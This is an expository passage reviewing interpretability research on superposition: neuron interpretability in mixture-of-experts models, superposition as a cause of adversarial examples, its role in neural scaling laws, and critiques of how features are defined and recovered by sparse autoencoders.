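In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with superposition: train networks that do not use it, find the feature directions in ordinary networks after training, or change a network just enough to make its feature directions easier to find. The second approach led to sparse autoencoders, which have had mixed results.

Superposition is easy to remove from the toy models by adding a penalty of λ(|h_1| + ... + |h_m|) to the loss. The network then stops representing unimportant features, because representing them would increase the penalty more than it reduced the rest of the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected losing such features to greatly harm the performance of language models, which store information about many people who appear in fewer than one in a million tokens.

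They saw a possible way around this problem. A neuron that serves two features, A and B, fires whenever either is present. Splitting it into one neuron for A and one for B doubles the number of neurons but barely changes the total number of firings. If a network used computing power only for the neurons that fire, sharing neurons would save almost no computation.

Mixture-of-experts models come closer to this than ordinary networks do. They divide their neurons into blocks called experts and run only a few on each token. Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would have less superposition. Herbst, Lee and Wermter tested this prediction with sparse probes in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). They found that the neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary layers, and that the difference grew as the models ran a smaller share of their experts.

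This supports the prediction about neurons, but it does not measure how many features share the layer's dimensions. Some of the difference may also arise because a neuron cannot respond to tokens that its expert never receives. However, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that, in a less formal audit, neurons in ordinary and mixture-of-experts models seemed about equally interpretable.

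### The case for interpreting neurons

Cammarata argues in an October 2026 essay that most neurons in modern networks are interpretable without any remedy. The essay is part of a recent return to studying neurons directly, as is work by Arora and colleagues on sparse descriptions in terms of neurons.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In the toy models, a neuron's secondary features appear in its weak activations, so this result suggests that the language model depends much less on such features than on the primary ones.

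Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later neurons used its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
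- **Simulation.** The researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, as a share of the most that such a replacement could repair.
- **Synthesis.** The agents wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest of the three because random text rarely resembles a neuron's main subject, so a description that covered only that subject could pass. Simulation is more demanding because it tests whether the predicted values can perform the neuron's function, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

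Inputs that seem unrelated can also look related once we examine the neuron's output. When a neuron in a language model fires, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it promotes the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure covers only concepts added on a single input, so it doesn't measure how many roles a neuron has across all inputs.

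Such neurons can be useful even if researchers don't fully understand them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally worked better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector changed a model's behavior about as effectively as trained methods did.

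### What counts as one meaning?

Cammarata's main figures, from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, depend more on judgment. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each of these two ends is called a "neuron pole". The audit estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

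In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that this result is not directly comparable with a later figure of 90%. A comparison within the same model is fairer. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Better tools and a different standard could both have contributed to this increase.

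The standard matters because neurons often respond to a chain of related things. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts the three as related extensions of one job. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single thing.

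Cammarata now describes the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars as a detector of V shapes, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share. The neuron also responds to fox faces, and round shapes inhibit it. This explanation is simpler than an arbitrary mixture, and it correctly covers images other than cats and cars. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

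According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning. The test is whether a later layer has to treat the neuron's inputs differently. If the layer needs to act on "do it yourself" but not on other words containing "iy", it has to combine the neuron that responds to both with other neurons, however closely related the two meanings are. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries about completeness, because neurons that seem harmless separately could perform a dangerous function together.

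Even if every neuron had a single meaning, there would still be superposition in the rest of the network. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and their output vectors all go into a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension. At most 1,600 of these vectors can be orthogonal to each other, so a later neuron that reads from the stream can pick up irrelevant signals from many other neurons.

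## Does superposition make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. It can be written as x + δ, where x is the original input and the perturbation δ has to stay below a chosen size. Changing every pixel of an image by at most two brightness levels out of 255 can be enough. An example made for one network often works on others.

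Researchers have proposed many explanations for why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, but they haven't agreed on one. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition could contribute, because an attacker can exploit interference that rarely matters on normal inputs.

### How small overlaps add up

Row i of W^T W shows how strongly each input feature affects the reading of feature i. Without superposition, the first row is (1, 0, 0, 0, ...). With superposition, it looks more like (1, e, −e, e, ...), where e is a small overlap.

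Suppose there are 300 other features and e = 0.1. On a normal input, few of them are active, and each one with a value of 1 shifts the reading by only 0.1. An attacker can change all 300 at once, raising those with positive overlaps and lowering those with negative ones. The table compares perturbations of length 0.1.

| Perturbation | Change in the reading |
|---|---|
| Feature 1 by 0.1, without superposition | 0.1 |
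| A random direction | about 0.01 |
| Each of the 300 other features by 0.0058 | 0.17 |
| Feature 1 by 0.05 and each of the others by 0.005 | 0.2 |

The last perturbation is the most harmful because it is proportional to the row. The row has length √(1 + 300 × 0.1²) = 2, so superposition doubles the largest change an attacker can cause. A bias of −0.1 would cancel the interference from one normally active feature, but not a shift of 0.2. In general, if the directions have length 1 and form a tight frame, the row has length √(n/m), so the largest possible change grows with the square root of the number of features per dimension.

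More training data would not solve the problem. If features are sparse, the best weights use superposition even with unlimited data.

The calculation assumes that the attacker can change each feature separately, as in the toy model, where features are input coordinates. Superposition does not make a perturbation applied directly to the hidden layer more effective. Moving h by 0.1 changes a reading along a unit vector by at most 0.1, however many features share the layer. For the argument to apply to an image classifier, small changes to pixels must be able to change many features slightly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that an attacker can do this layer by layer, using the errors from one layer to attack the next.

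### Attacks on the toy models

Elhage and colleagues attacked the ReLU output model with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. Attacks on very sparse inputs were hard to find by gradient descent, because the output ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and provided no gradient. The researchers instead calculated the best attack on each feature from its row of W^T W and used the most harmful of these attacks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

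They also tried adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data. It reduced superposition, but eliminating it required perturbations as large as 80% of the input's length.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a more conventional attack, which adds a little noise to avoid zero gradients and then takes one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where features formed antipodal pairs. They had no explanation for the dip, but it suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

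Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make models look more robust, since fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. Their adversarial training experiment avoids this problem by comparing models at the same sparsity. Models trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs had fewer features per dimension than ordinary models, and were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

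### Calculating the best attack

In these experiments, any increase in reconstruction error counts as damage. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a classification task, which makes it possible to check whether an attack has changed the correct answer. The network receives evidence for each of n classes, compresses it into m dimensions and has to name the class with the most evidence. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

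Let W_e be the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layer, and let w_s and w_t be the directions along which the network reads the original class and the attacker's target class. A perturbation δ changes the gap between their scores by (w_t − w_s) · W_e δ. For a fixed length of δ, this is largest when

δ is proportional to W_e^T (w_t − w_s)

The trained networks encode and read out each class along nearly the same direction. The attack therefore changes the evidence for class i in proportion to W_i · (W_t − W_s), where W_i is the direction for class i, s is the original class and t is the target class. If the directions are orthogonal, the attack changes only the evidence for the original and target classes.

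One of the paper's examples has three classes in two dimensions, with W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0, 1). If W_3 = (1, 1)/√2, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 is proportional to (−1, 1, 0) and doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If W_3 = (1, −1)/√2, the best attack is proportional to (−1, 1, −√2), so it changes the evidence for class 3 the most, although class 3 is neither the original class nor the target.

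Attacks found by gradient descent closely matched the formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, so a gradient attack should find it with or without superposition.

The control experiments are more informative. When the width equaled the number of classes, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With more classes than dimensions, accuracy under attack fell as the classes became more crowded:

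| Width m | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes cannot explain the whole effect, because accuracy was 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% for eight classes in two dimensions. Having more classes could still make the task more fragile by reducing the leading class's margin.

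The formula may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks' directions differ only by a rotation, their inner products are the same, and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing the correlations in the data. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. When each class tended to occur with its neighbors on a circle, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

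### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. If attacks exploit overlaps between the class directions, an attack that turns a truck into a car should also change the scores of uninvolved classes, such as horse and ship, in a predictable pattern. The table shows how closely successful attacks matched this prediction, excluding the original and target classes. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 2/255.

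| Width m | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with the predicted pattern | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlaps clearly shape the attacks on narrow networks, although some agreement is inevitable at m = 2 because two numbers determine all ten scores. A similar pattern appeared without a narrow layer: as stronger weight decay reduced the representation's effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

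The last column is harder to explain if superposition is the main cause. Widening the layer removed most of the overlap but barely improved accuracy under attack. Of the images each network classified correctly without an attack, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack at m = 2 and 15% at m = 10. Stevinson and colleagues use the same column to argue that low capacity does not cause the vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with width. The data are compatible with both readings. The earlier layers may still have used superposition, which the experiment did not control.

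Shared geometry may not explain transfer in every classifier either. When the researchers started from a network pretrained on a much larger set of images, the class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between runs.

Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. With the number of active latents fixed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks with less error, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could not think of another explanation, but one possibility is that adversarial training makes activations vary in fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

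They also found that attacks activate more latents. In the last group of layers, clean images activated 126 latents on average, while images attacked over many gradient steps activated 351. Attacks that move many overlapping features would have this effect. But the autoencoders had learned to describe normal images, so they may need more latents for any unusual activation.

### Does robustness require less superposition?

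If superposition were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should generally reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on several types of image classifier, using their entropy-based count of effective features, F. The result depended on task difficulty and network size.

- **Task difficulty.** With two classes, adversarial training increased F to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it reduced F by up to 60%.
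- **Network size.** In networks with one hidden layer, F fell when the layer had 8 neurons and rose when it had 512, even with ten classes.
- **Depth.** In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. The increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that defend against attacks, while those without it have to drop features. The results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. But they don't show that superposition is harmless, because a network could become more robust in other ways while its superposition increases. F is also an uncertain measure of superposition. It may rise even as activations become easier to reconstruct, so these results don't directly contradict those of Gorton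 and Lewis.

Even where adversarial training does reduce superposition, the reduction might be a side effect. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the correct class but that a small perturbation can reverse. As evidence, they perturbed images towards a wrong class, labeled them with that class and trained a new network on them. The new network still classified normal images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained useful information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations could contain interfering combinations of useful features.

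*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two theories in a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70, which stood for non-robust features, by 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. The adversarially trained network had less superposition because it represented fewer features.

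The setup makes this outcome likely. By the paper's formulas, the perturbations were about 1 in length, while a weak feature's value never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could easily erase or imitate it. The model also reconstructs its input rather than predicting classes, a large departure from the original theory. But the experiment shows how adversarial training can reduce superposition simply by removing fragile features. Finding less superposition in robust networks is therefore not enough to show that superposition made the ordinary ones vulnerable.

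### Sufficient, necessary or main cause?

In the toy models, superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. Networks with overlapping directions had adversarial examples, while the otherwise similar network with orthogonal directions had none.

Networks can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without superposition. Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) gave an older explanation, that many small changes to an input add up even in a linear model. Suppose a detector reads a single feature from the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, using a weight vector of length 1 whose entries are all equal in size. Changing every number by 2/255 in the harmful direction shifts the reading by 2/255 × √3072 ≈ 0.43, whereas changes of the same size with random signs typically shift it by only about 0.008. The detector is vulnerable even though no second feature interferes with it.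 Stevinson and colleagues see the two explanations as complementary, with superposition determining which directions are sensitive, and they claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

Researchers do not know whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability in real networks. Gorton and Lewis take this possibility seriously, while Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to speculate about how much superposition contributes in practice. To test it, researchers would need to change the amount of superposition in a trained classifier and measure the effect on robustness, but Gorton and Lewis know of no method for doing so. Bereska and colleagues propose limiting superposition with activation functions such as SoLU. But the experiments on small vision models showed that SoLU changes more than interference, so a gain in robustness could have another cause.

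## Does superposition explain neural scaling laws?

A neural scaling law describes how a network's loss falls as its size, training data or training time increases. The usual form is a power law:

L = L_0 + C/X^α

Here X is the resource, such as the number of parameters, and L_0 is the loss that remains however large X becomes. Doubling X multiplies the rest of the loss by 2^(−α), so a larger α means the loss falls faster. According to *The Depth Delusion* (2026), a well-known 2020 fit for language models by Kaplan and others had no L_0 and an exponent of 0.076 for the number of parameters. At that rate, doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by about 5%.

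AI developers use scaling laws to predict how well larger models will perform, but researchers have not agreed on why the laws hold. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore propose that wider models have lower loss because their features interfere with each other less.

### Dropped features and overlapping features

Liu and colleagues studied a version of the ReLU output model in which some features activate more often than others. Suppose the i-th most frequent feature activates with probability proportional to i^(−a).

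In what they call weak superposition, the network represents roughly the m most frequent features and drops the rest. Each dropped feature adds to the loss in proportion to how often it is active, so for a above 1 the loss is proportional to

the sum over i > m of i^(−a) ≈ m^(−(a − 1))/(a − 1)

The exponent for width is therefore a − 1. The loss follows a power law only because the frequencies do, and if they fell exponentially, the loss would too.

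In strong superposition, the network represents every feature, so the loss comes from interference, which depends on the squared overlaps between feature directions. Suppose the directions are random and have length 1. If we choose coordinates in which W_i is the first axis, the overlap W_i · W_j is the first coordinate of W_j. The squares of W_j's m coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same average, so the average squared overlap is 1/m.

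A typical overlap is about 0.032 with 1,000 dimensions and about 0.022 with 2,000. Doubling the width therefore reduces overlaps by about 30%, but it halves their squares and so halves the squared error from interference. The ReLU and the bias remove some of this error. According to the mean-field theory of Guo and colleagues, the rest is still proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions.

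Training can't make features overlap much less than random directions do. With ten features per dimension, the average squared overlap is at least about 0.9/m, by the argument behind the Welch bound. This is why the predicted exponent depends little on the data.

Liu and colleagues compared the two regimes by adjusting weight decay. Ordinary weight decay makes the network drop rare features, while a negative coefficient lengthens the feature vectors, so the network keeps every feature. The experiments therefore show how the loss behaves in each regime, but not which regime a network would enter without this adjustment.

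In strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. The exception was when frequencies followed a steep power law, in which case the loss exponent approached 2(a − 1). The table shows what these formulas predict.

| Frequency exponent a | Weak superposition: exponent | Loss left after doubling the width | Strong superposition: exponent | Loss left after doubling the width |
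|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 93% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 71% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 25% |

The geometry may explain the steep case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the directions of the more frequent features in these networks resemble an equiangular tight frame, which can hold at most m(m + 1)/2 directions. If the network represents on the order of m² features well and the others poorly, the loss from the others falls as (m²)^(−(a − 1)) = m^(−2(a − 1)).

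### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues applied this theory to language models by treating tokens as features, because token frequencies are known. The last part of a language model, the head, has a vector for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of the final activation vector with a token's vector gives that token's score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The smallest GPT-2 model has about 50,000 such vectors in 768 dimensions.

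Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent a close to 1. If tokens are the features, the predicted loss exponent is near 0 in weak superposition and 1 in strong superposition. The toy model uses squared error and language models use cross-entropy, but small errors in the scores increase cross-entropy in proportion to their square, so the 1/m prediction can carry over.

The researchers examined four families of open models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The lengths of the token vectors suggested that the heads represent the whole vocabulary, as in strong superposition. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, but the measurements were noisy and the researchers did not fit an exponent to them. They also measured the models' losses on four text datasets and fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width. Converting the published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models to width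 gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both values are close to 1, although each is at least two error bars below it. They are far from the value near 0 that weak superposition predicts for tokens. This is the strongest part of the test, but it depends on tokens being the right features. In their slides on *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, the researchers call this a "naive mapping". If the relevant features were others whose frequencies fall as i^(−1.9), weak superposition would also predict an exponent of 0.9. Evidence from other layers suggests that models represent many features besides tokens.

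The overlaps in the head are weaker evidence. Random vectors have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained head would pass the same test. The designers also choose both the vocabulary size and the number of dimensions, so the head has more tokens than dimensions regardless of what the model learns.

The fitted exponent also depends on how much of the loss is attributed to causes other than width. Suppose the part due to width is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 at widths of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, so the true exponent is 1. Subtracting 0.1 too little from the total loss would give an estimated exponent of 0.79 over this range, and subtracting 0.1 too much would give 1.40. The fit by Liu and colleagues had 18 adjustable parameters, so the small error bar on the exponent depends on the assumed formula being correct.

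Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the head but do not identify what causes the loss to fall across the whole network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature statistics.

### Separating width from depth

Wider language models usually have more layers too. If depth grows in proportion to width, a loss that falls as 1/depth also falls as 1/width, so we cannot tell from the exponent alone which of the two is responsible.

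Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, address this with a formula that has separate terms for training time τ, width m and depth ℓ:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0

They attribute the width term to superposition and the depth term to layers that do similar work and whose errors average out. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. At the best shape for a given number of parameters N, ℓ is proportional to m, so N is proportional to m³. The loss due to size then falls as N^(−1/3).

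An exponent of 1/3 for the part of the loss that depends on model size is compatible with the much smaller exponent of 0.076 for the total loss. If that part makes up only 23% of the total, the total loss appears to scale with an exponent of 0.076.

The formula fits published losses for several model families, but the evidence for the width term is limited. Liu and Gore estimated three coefficients from six Pythia models, and they acknowledge that the results are less conclusive for width and depth than for time. The Chinchilla models vary more in shape and better support the width and depth terms. In a third family, Farseer, width and depth are exactly proportional, so a fit cannot separate the two terms. These fits also fixed the exponents in advance, whereas an earlier joint fit, shown in the slides, estimated them as 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth.

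The follow-up papers that support the 1/m law come largely from the same research group, and work by others uses the idea without testing it directly. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), motivated by the 1/m result, ask how a model should divide its parameters between width and depth. They trained small language models in 152 shapes and estimated that the best depth grows as N^0.46, whereas Liu and Gore's formula implies N^(1/3). This result does not support the formula, but it may not contradict it either, because the formula describes large models. The largest model in the experiment had 50 million parameters, and Liu and Gore had excluded even the Pythia models with 70 and 160 million from their width and depth fit as too small. *The Depth Delusion* also disputes that depth and width scale with equal exponents, arguing that their rates are very different.

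### Rival explanations

Most other explanations trace the exponent to the data. In Sharma and Kaplan's explanation, the inputs lie near a curved surface (a manifold) with d dimensions, far fewer than the raw input has. A network divides this surface into small regions and approximates the correct output in each one. The number of regions is proportional to the number of parameters N, so the spacing between them shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the approximation is linear within each region, its error is proportional to the spacing squared, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). A 12-dimensional surface would give an exponent of 1/3.

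Michaud and others propose another explanation, in which a model learns many separate skills in order of how often they are useful. If the frequency of the i-th most common skill is proportional to i^(−a), and the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of parameters N, the loss from unlearned skills falls as N^(−(a − 1)). This is the same calculation as for weak superposition, with skills in place of features and parameters in place of dimensions.

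These explanations predict different results when the data change. Suppose researchers trained the same architecture on several datasets in which rare features were progressively rarer. If models learn skills in order of frequency, the exponent should rise each time. Under strong superposition, the exponent for width should stay near 1 and only the coefficient should change, until the frequencies fall very steeply. Under the manifold explanation, the exponent should change only if the dimension d changes.

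Existing language models don't settle the question, because they were mostly trained on similar text. Liu and Gore cite a calculation based on the statistics of language that predicts an exponent of 0.14–0.19 for the amount of training data. The Chinchilla study reported 0.28, and a later reanalysis of its data gave 0.37. Liu and Gore suggest that data statistics may determine the exponent early in training and other mechanisms later, so both kinds of explanation could be partly right.

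*Scaling Laws and Superposition* (2024), a short note, uses scaling laws to argue against a strong form of the superposition hypothesis, in which superposition is a complete theory of how networks represent features. It argues that this cannot be true if different models learn the same features. The strong regime of the toy model seems to avoid this conflict, since networks of every width represent the same n features and wider ones have less interference between them. Real models of different sizes might still learn different features.

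### Power laws in training time

Superposition might also affect how quickly the loss falls during training. Zixin Jessie Chen, Hao Chen and colleagues tested this in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* with 1,024 features, where the i-th feature's frequency is proportional to i^(−a). The network has to output each feature multiplied by i^(−b), so b determines how quickly importance declines with i.

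Without superposition, the network learns each feature separately, at a rate proportional to its frequency. After time t, it has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) features. The loss from the rest is proportional to

t^(−(a + 2b − 1)/a)

At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is only 0.09, so halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as long.

To create superposition, the researchers compressed the features into 512 or fewer dimensions along fixed random directions and trained the network to process the compressed vectors. In the middle of training, the exponent was close to 1 whatever the values of a and b, so doubling the training time roughly halved the loss. The random directions mix common and rare features, and the network learned the features in parallel instead of one after another. Later in training, the limited width stopped further progress.

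The researchers measured this exponent but did not derive it. It appeared only with a ReLU and a trainable bias. The comparison network without superposition lacked these, so the difference between the two networks isn't due to superposition alone. The final loss fell faster with width than the 1/m law predicts, with an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01.

Language models seem to learn more slowly than this. Liu and Gore fitted the time exponent freely for four Pythia models and found values between 0.31 and 0.37. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives an exponent of 1/3 without using superposition. As a model becomes confident about the next token, softmax and cross-entropy loss make its gradients shrink as a power law, which slows learning. Chen and colleagues used squared error instead, so their toy model lacks this effect.

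In Liu and Gore's formula, superposition therefore explains only the width term. They calculate that when a model's shape and amount of training data are optimal for a given computing budget, training, width and depth contribute to the reducible loss in the ratio 3:2:1. Even if their theory is correct, interference between features would account for only a third of that loss.

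## What are the main objections and alternatives to the superposition hypothesis?

Most critics of the superposition hypothesis accept that toy models use superposition, but question whether the idea describes trained networks, where nobody has a list of the features and researchers have to decide what counts as one.

### What counts as a feature?

Under the loosest of the three definitions that Elhage and colleagues considered, a feature is any function of the input. Every layer with at least two dimensions then uses superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons that output x_1 and x_2, and we count x_3 = x_1 + x_2 as a third feature. Give the features the directions

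W_1 = (2/3, −1/3), W_2 = (−1/3, 2/3), W_3 = (1/3, 1/3)

Then x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 = (x_1, x_2), which is the layer's activation. Every pair of directions overlaps, and a linear decoder recovers all three features perfectly. The layer meets both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions for superposition, with three features in two dimensions, but only because we chose to count the sum as a feature.

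Elhage and colleagues were dissatisfied with this definition because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat + car" seems to be a mixture of them. Their second definition, any property a human can understand, excludes most such mixtures and lets researchers list features before they examine the network. But it also excludes features nobody understands yet, such as a chemical structure that the protein-folding model AlphaFold might discover.

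They preferred the third definition, that a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, although they called it "slightly circular". With this definition, an experiment could identify the properties that have their own neurons in very wide networks, then count how many of them a narrow network represents. But features can share a neuron by accident even in a wide network, so this experiment could miss many of them.

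*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) instead defines features as units that cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors. This definition excludes x_1 + x_2 without relying on human understanding or a larger network, but researchers have to know what the simpler factors are to apply it.

These problems make the general claim that trained networks use superposition easier to confirm than to refute. Researchers could confirm it for a layer by choosing in advance more properties than the layer has dimensions, then showing that the network represents and uses them all. If they failed to show this, a defender could always say that they had chosen the wrong properties. An experiment can count against a theory only if the theory makes more specific assumptions about the features.

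### Do the activations determine the features?

One objection is that "more features than dimensions" might describe researchers' method rather than the network. The values of a layer's m neurons already describe its activations exactly, without superposition. Researchers prefer to describe the same activations with a dictionary of a million directions because few of those directions are active at once.

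The sparsest description can be wrong. In absorption, described earlier, a rarer feature occurs only when a more common one does. A sparsity penalty then favors folding the common feature into the rarer feature's latent, even though this does not improve reconstruction.

Theoretical work has found the same problem more generally. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Cui and others, analyzes autoencoders on data with known features and, according to Shi and colleagues' summary, finds that the best solutions recover those features only under strict sparsity conditions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Tang and others, attributes absorbed and dead latents to the training objective. Unique recovery also requires the dictionary to have a property such as low coherence or restricted isometry, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse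 Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether trained autoencoders meet such conditions.

These results are evidence about the methods, not about whether networks use superposition. Absorption, for example, can occur even when the features' directions are orthogonal. Other theorems show that the features are unique under certain assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves this for a case where the number of features is unknown, by identifying the smallest set of features that explains the data.

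*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, assumes that every activation is a sum of at most k directions from a list of n, that these directions satisfy a version of restricted isometry, and that the features vary freely in every combination of k. Under these assumptions, no dictionary that satisfies the same kind of isometry condition can describe the activations exactly with fewer than k active entries at a time. Any such dictionary with fewer than n directions must sometimes use at least 2k.

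The paper illustrates the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person needs to describe a tree alone, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of one.

If the assumptions hold, n is a property of the activations and not of the method. Nobody has verified them for a real network, so Peng and colleagues tested a consequence. Small dictionaries should recover the most common features, and larger ones should keep them and add others. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn text into vectors:

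- About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had matches in all five larger sizes.
- Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. The directions found by PCA mostly had no matches, and at most 15% matched.
- Some broad features disappeared as dictionaries grew, then returned in still larger ones, as the theory predicted.

An arbitrary method would be unlikely to produce this much agreement. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, and such vectors typically have thousands of dimensions. The first result is therefore better evidence that features are stable than that they outnumber dimensions.

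Dictionaries trained from different random starts also partly agree. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and others in which the latents that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents were concentrated in subspaces that also reappeared. Some differences between dictionaries may therefore come from different choices of axes within the same subspace, which would make sense if some features occupy more than one dimension.

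### Features that are circles or curves

Some features can't be described by a single direction, and the days of the week are the best-known example. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and others used sparse autoencoders to search for such features and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days and months as circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday. Replacing only the part of a layer's activation in the circle's subspace with that from another prompt had most of the effect of replacing the layer's whole activation.

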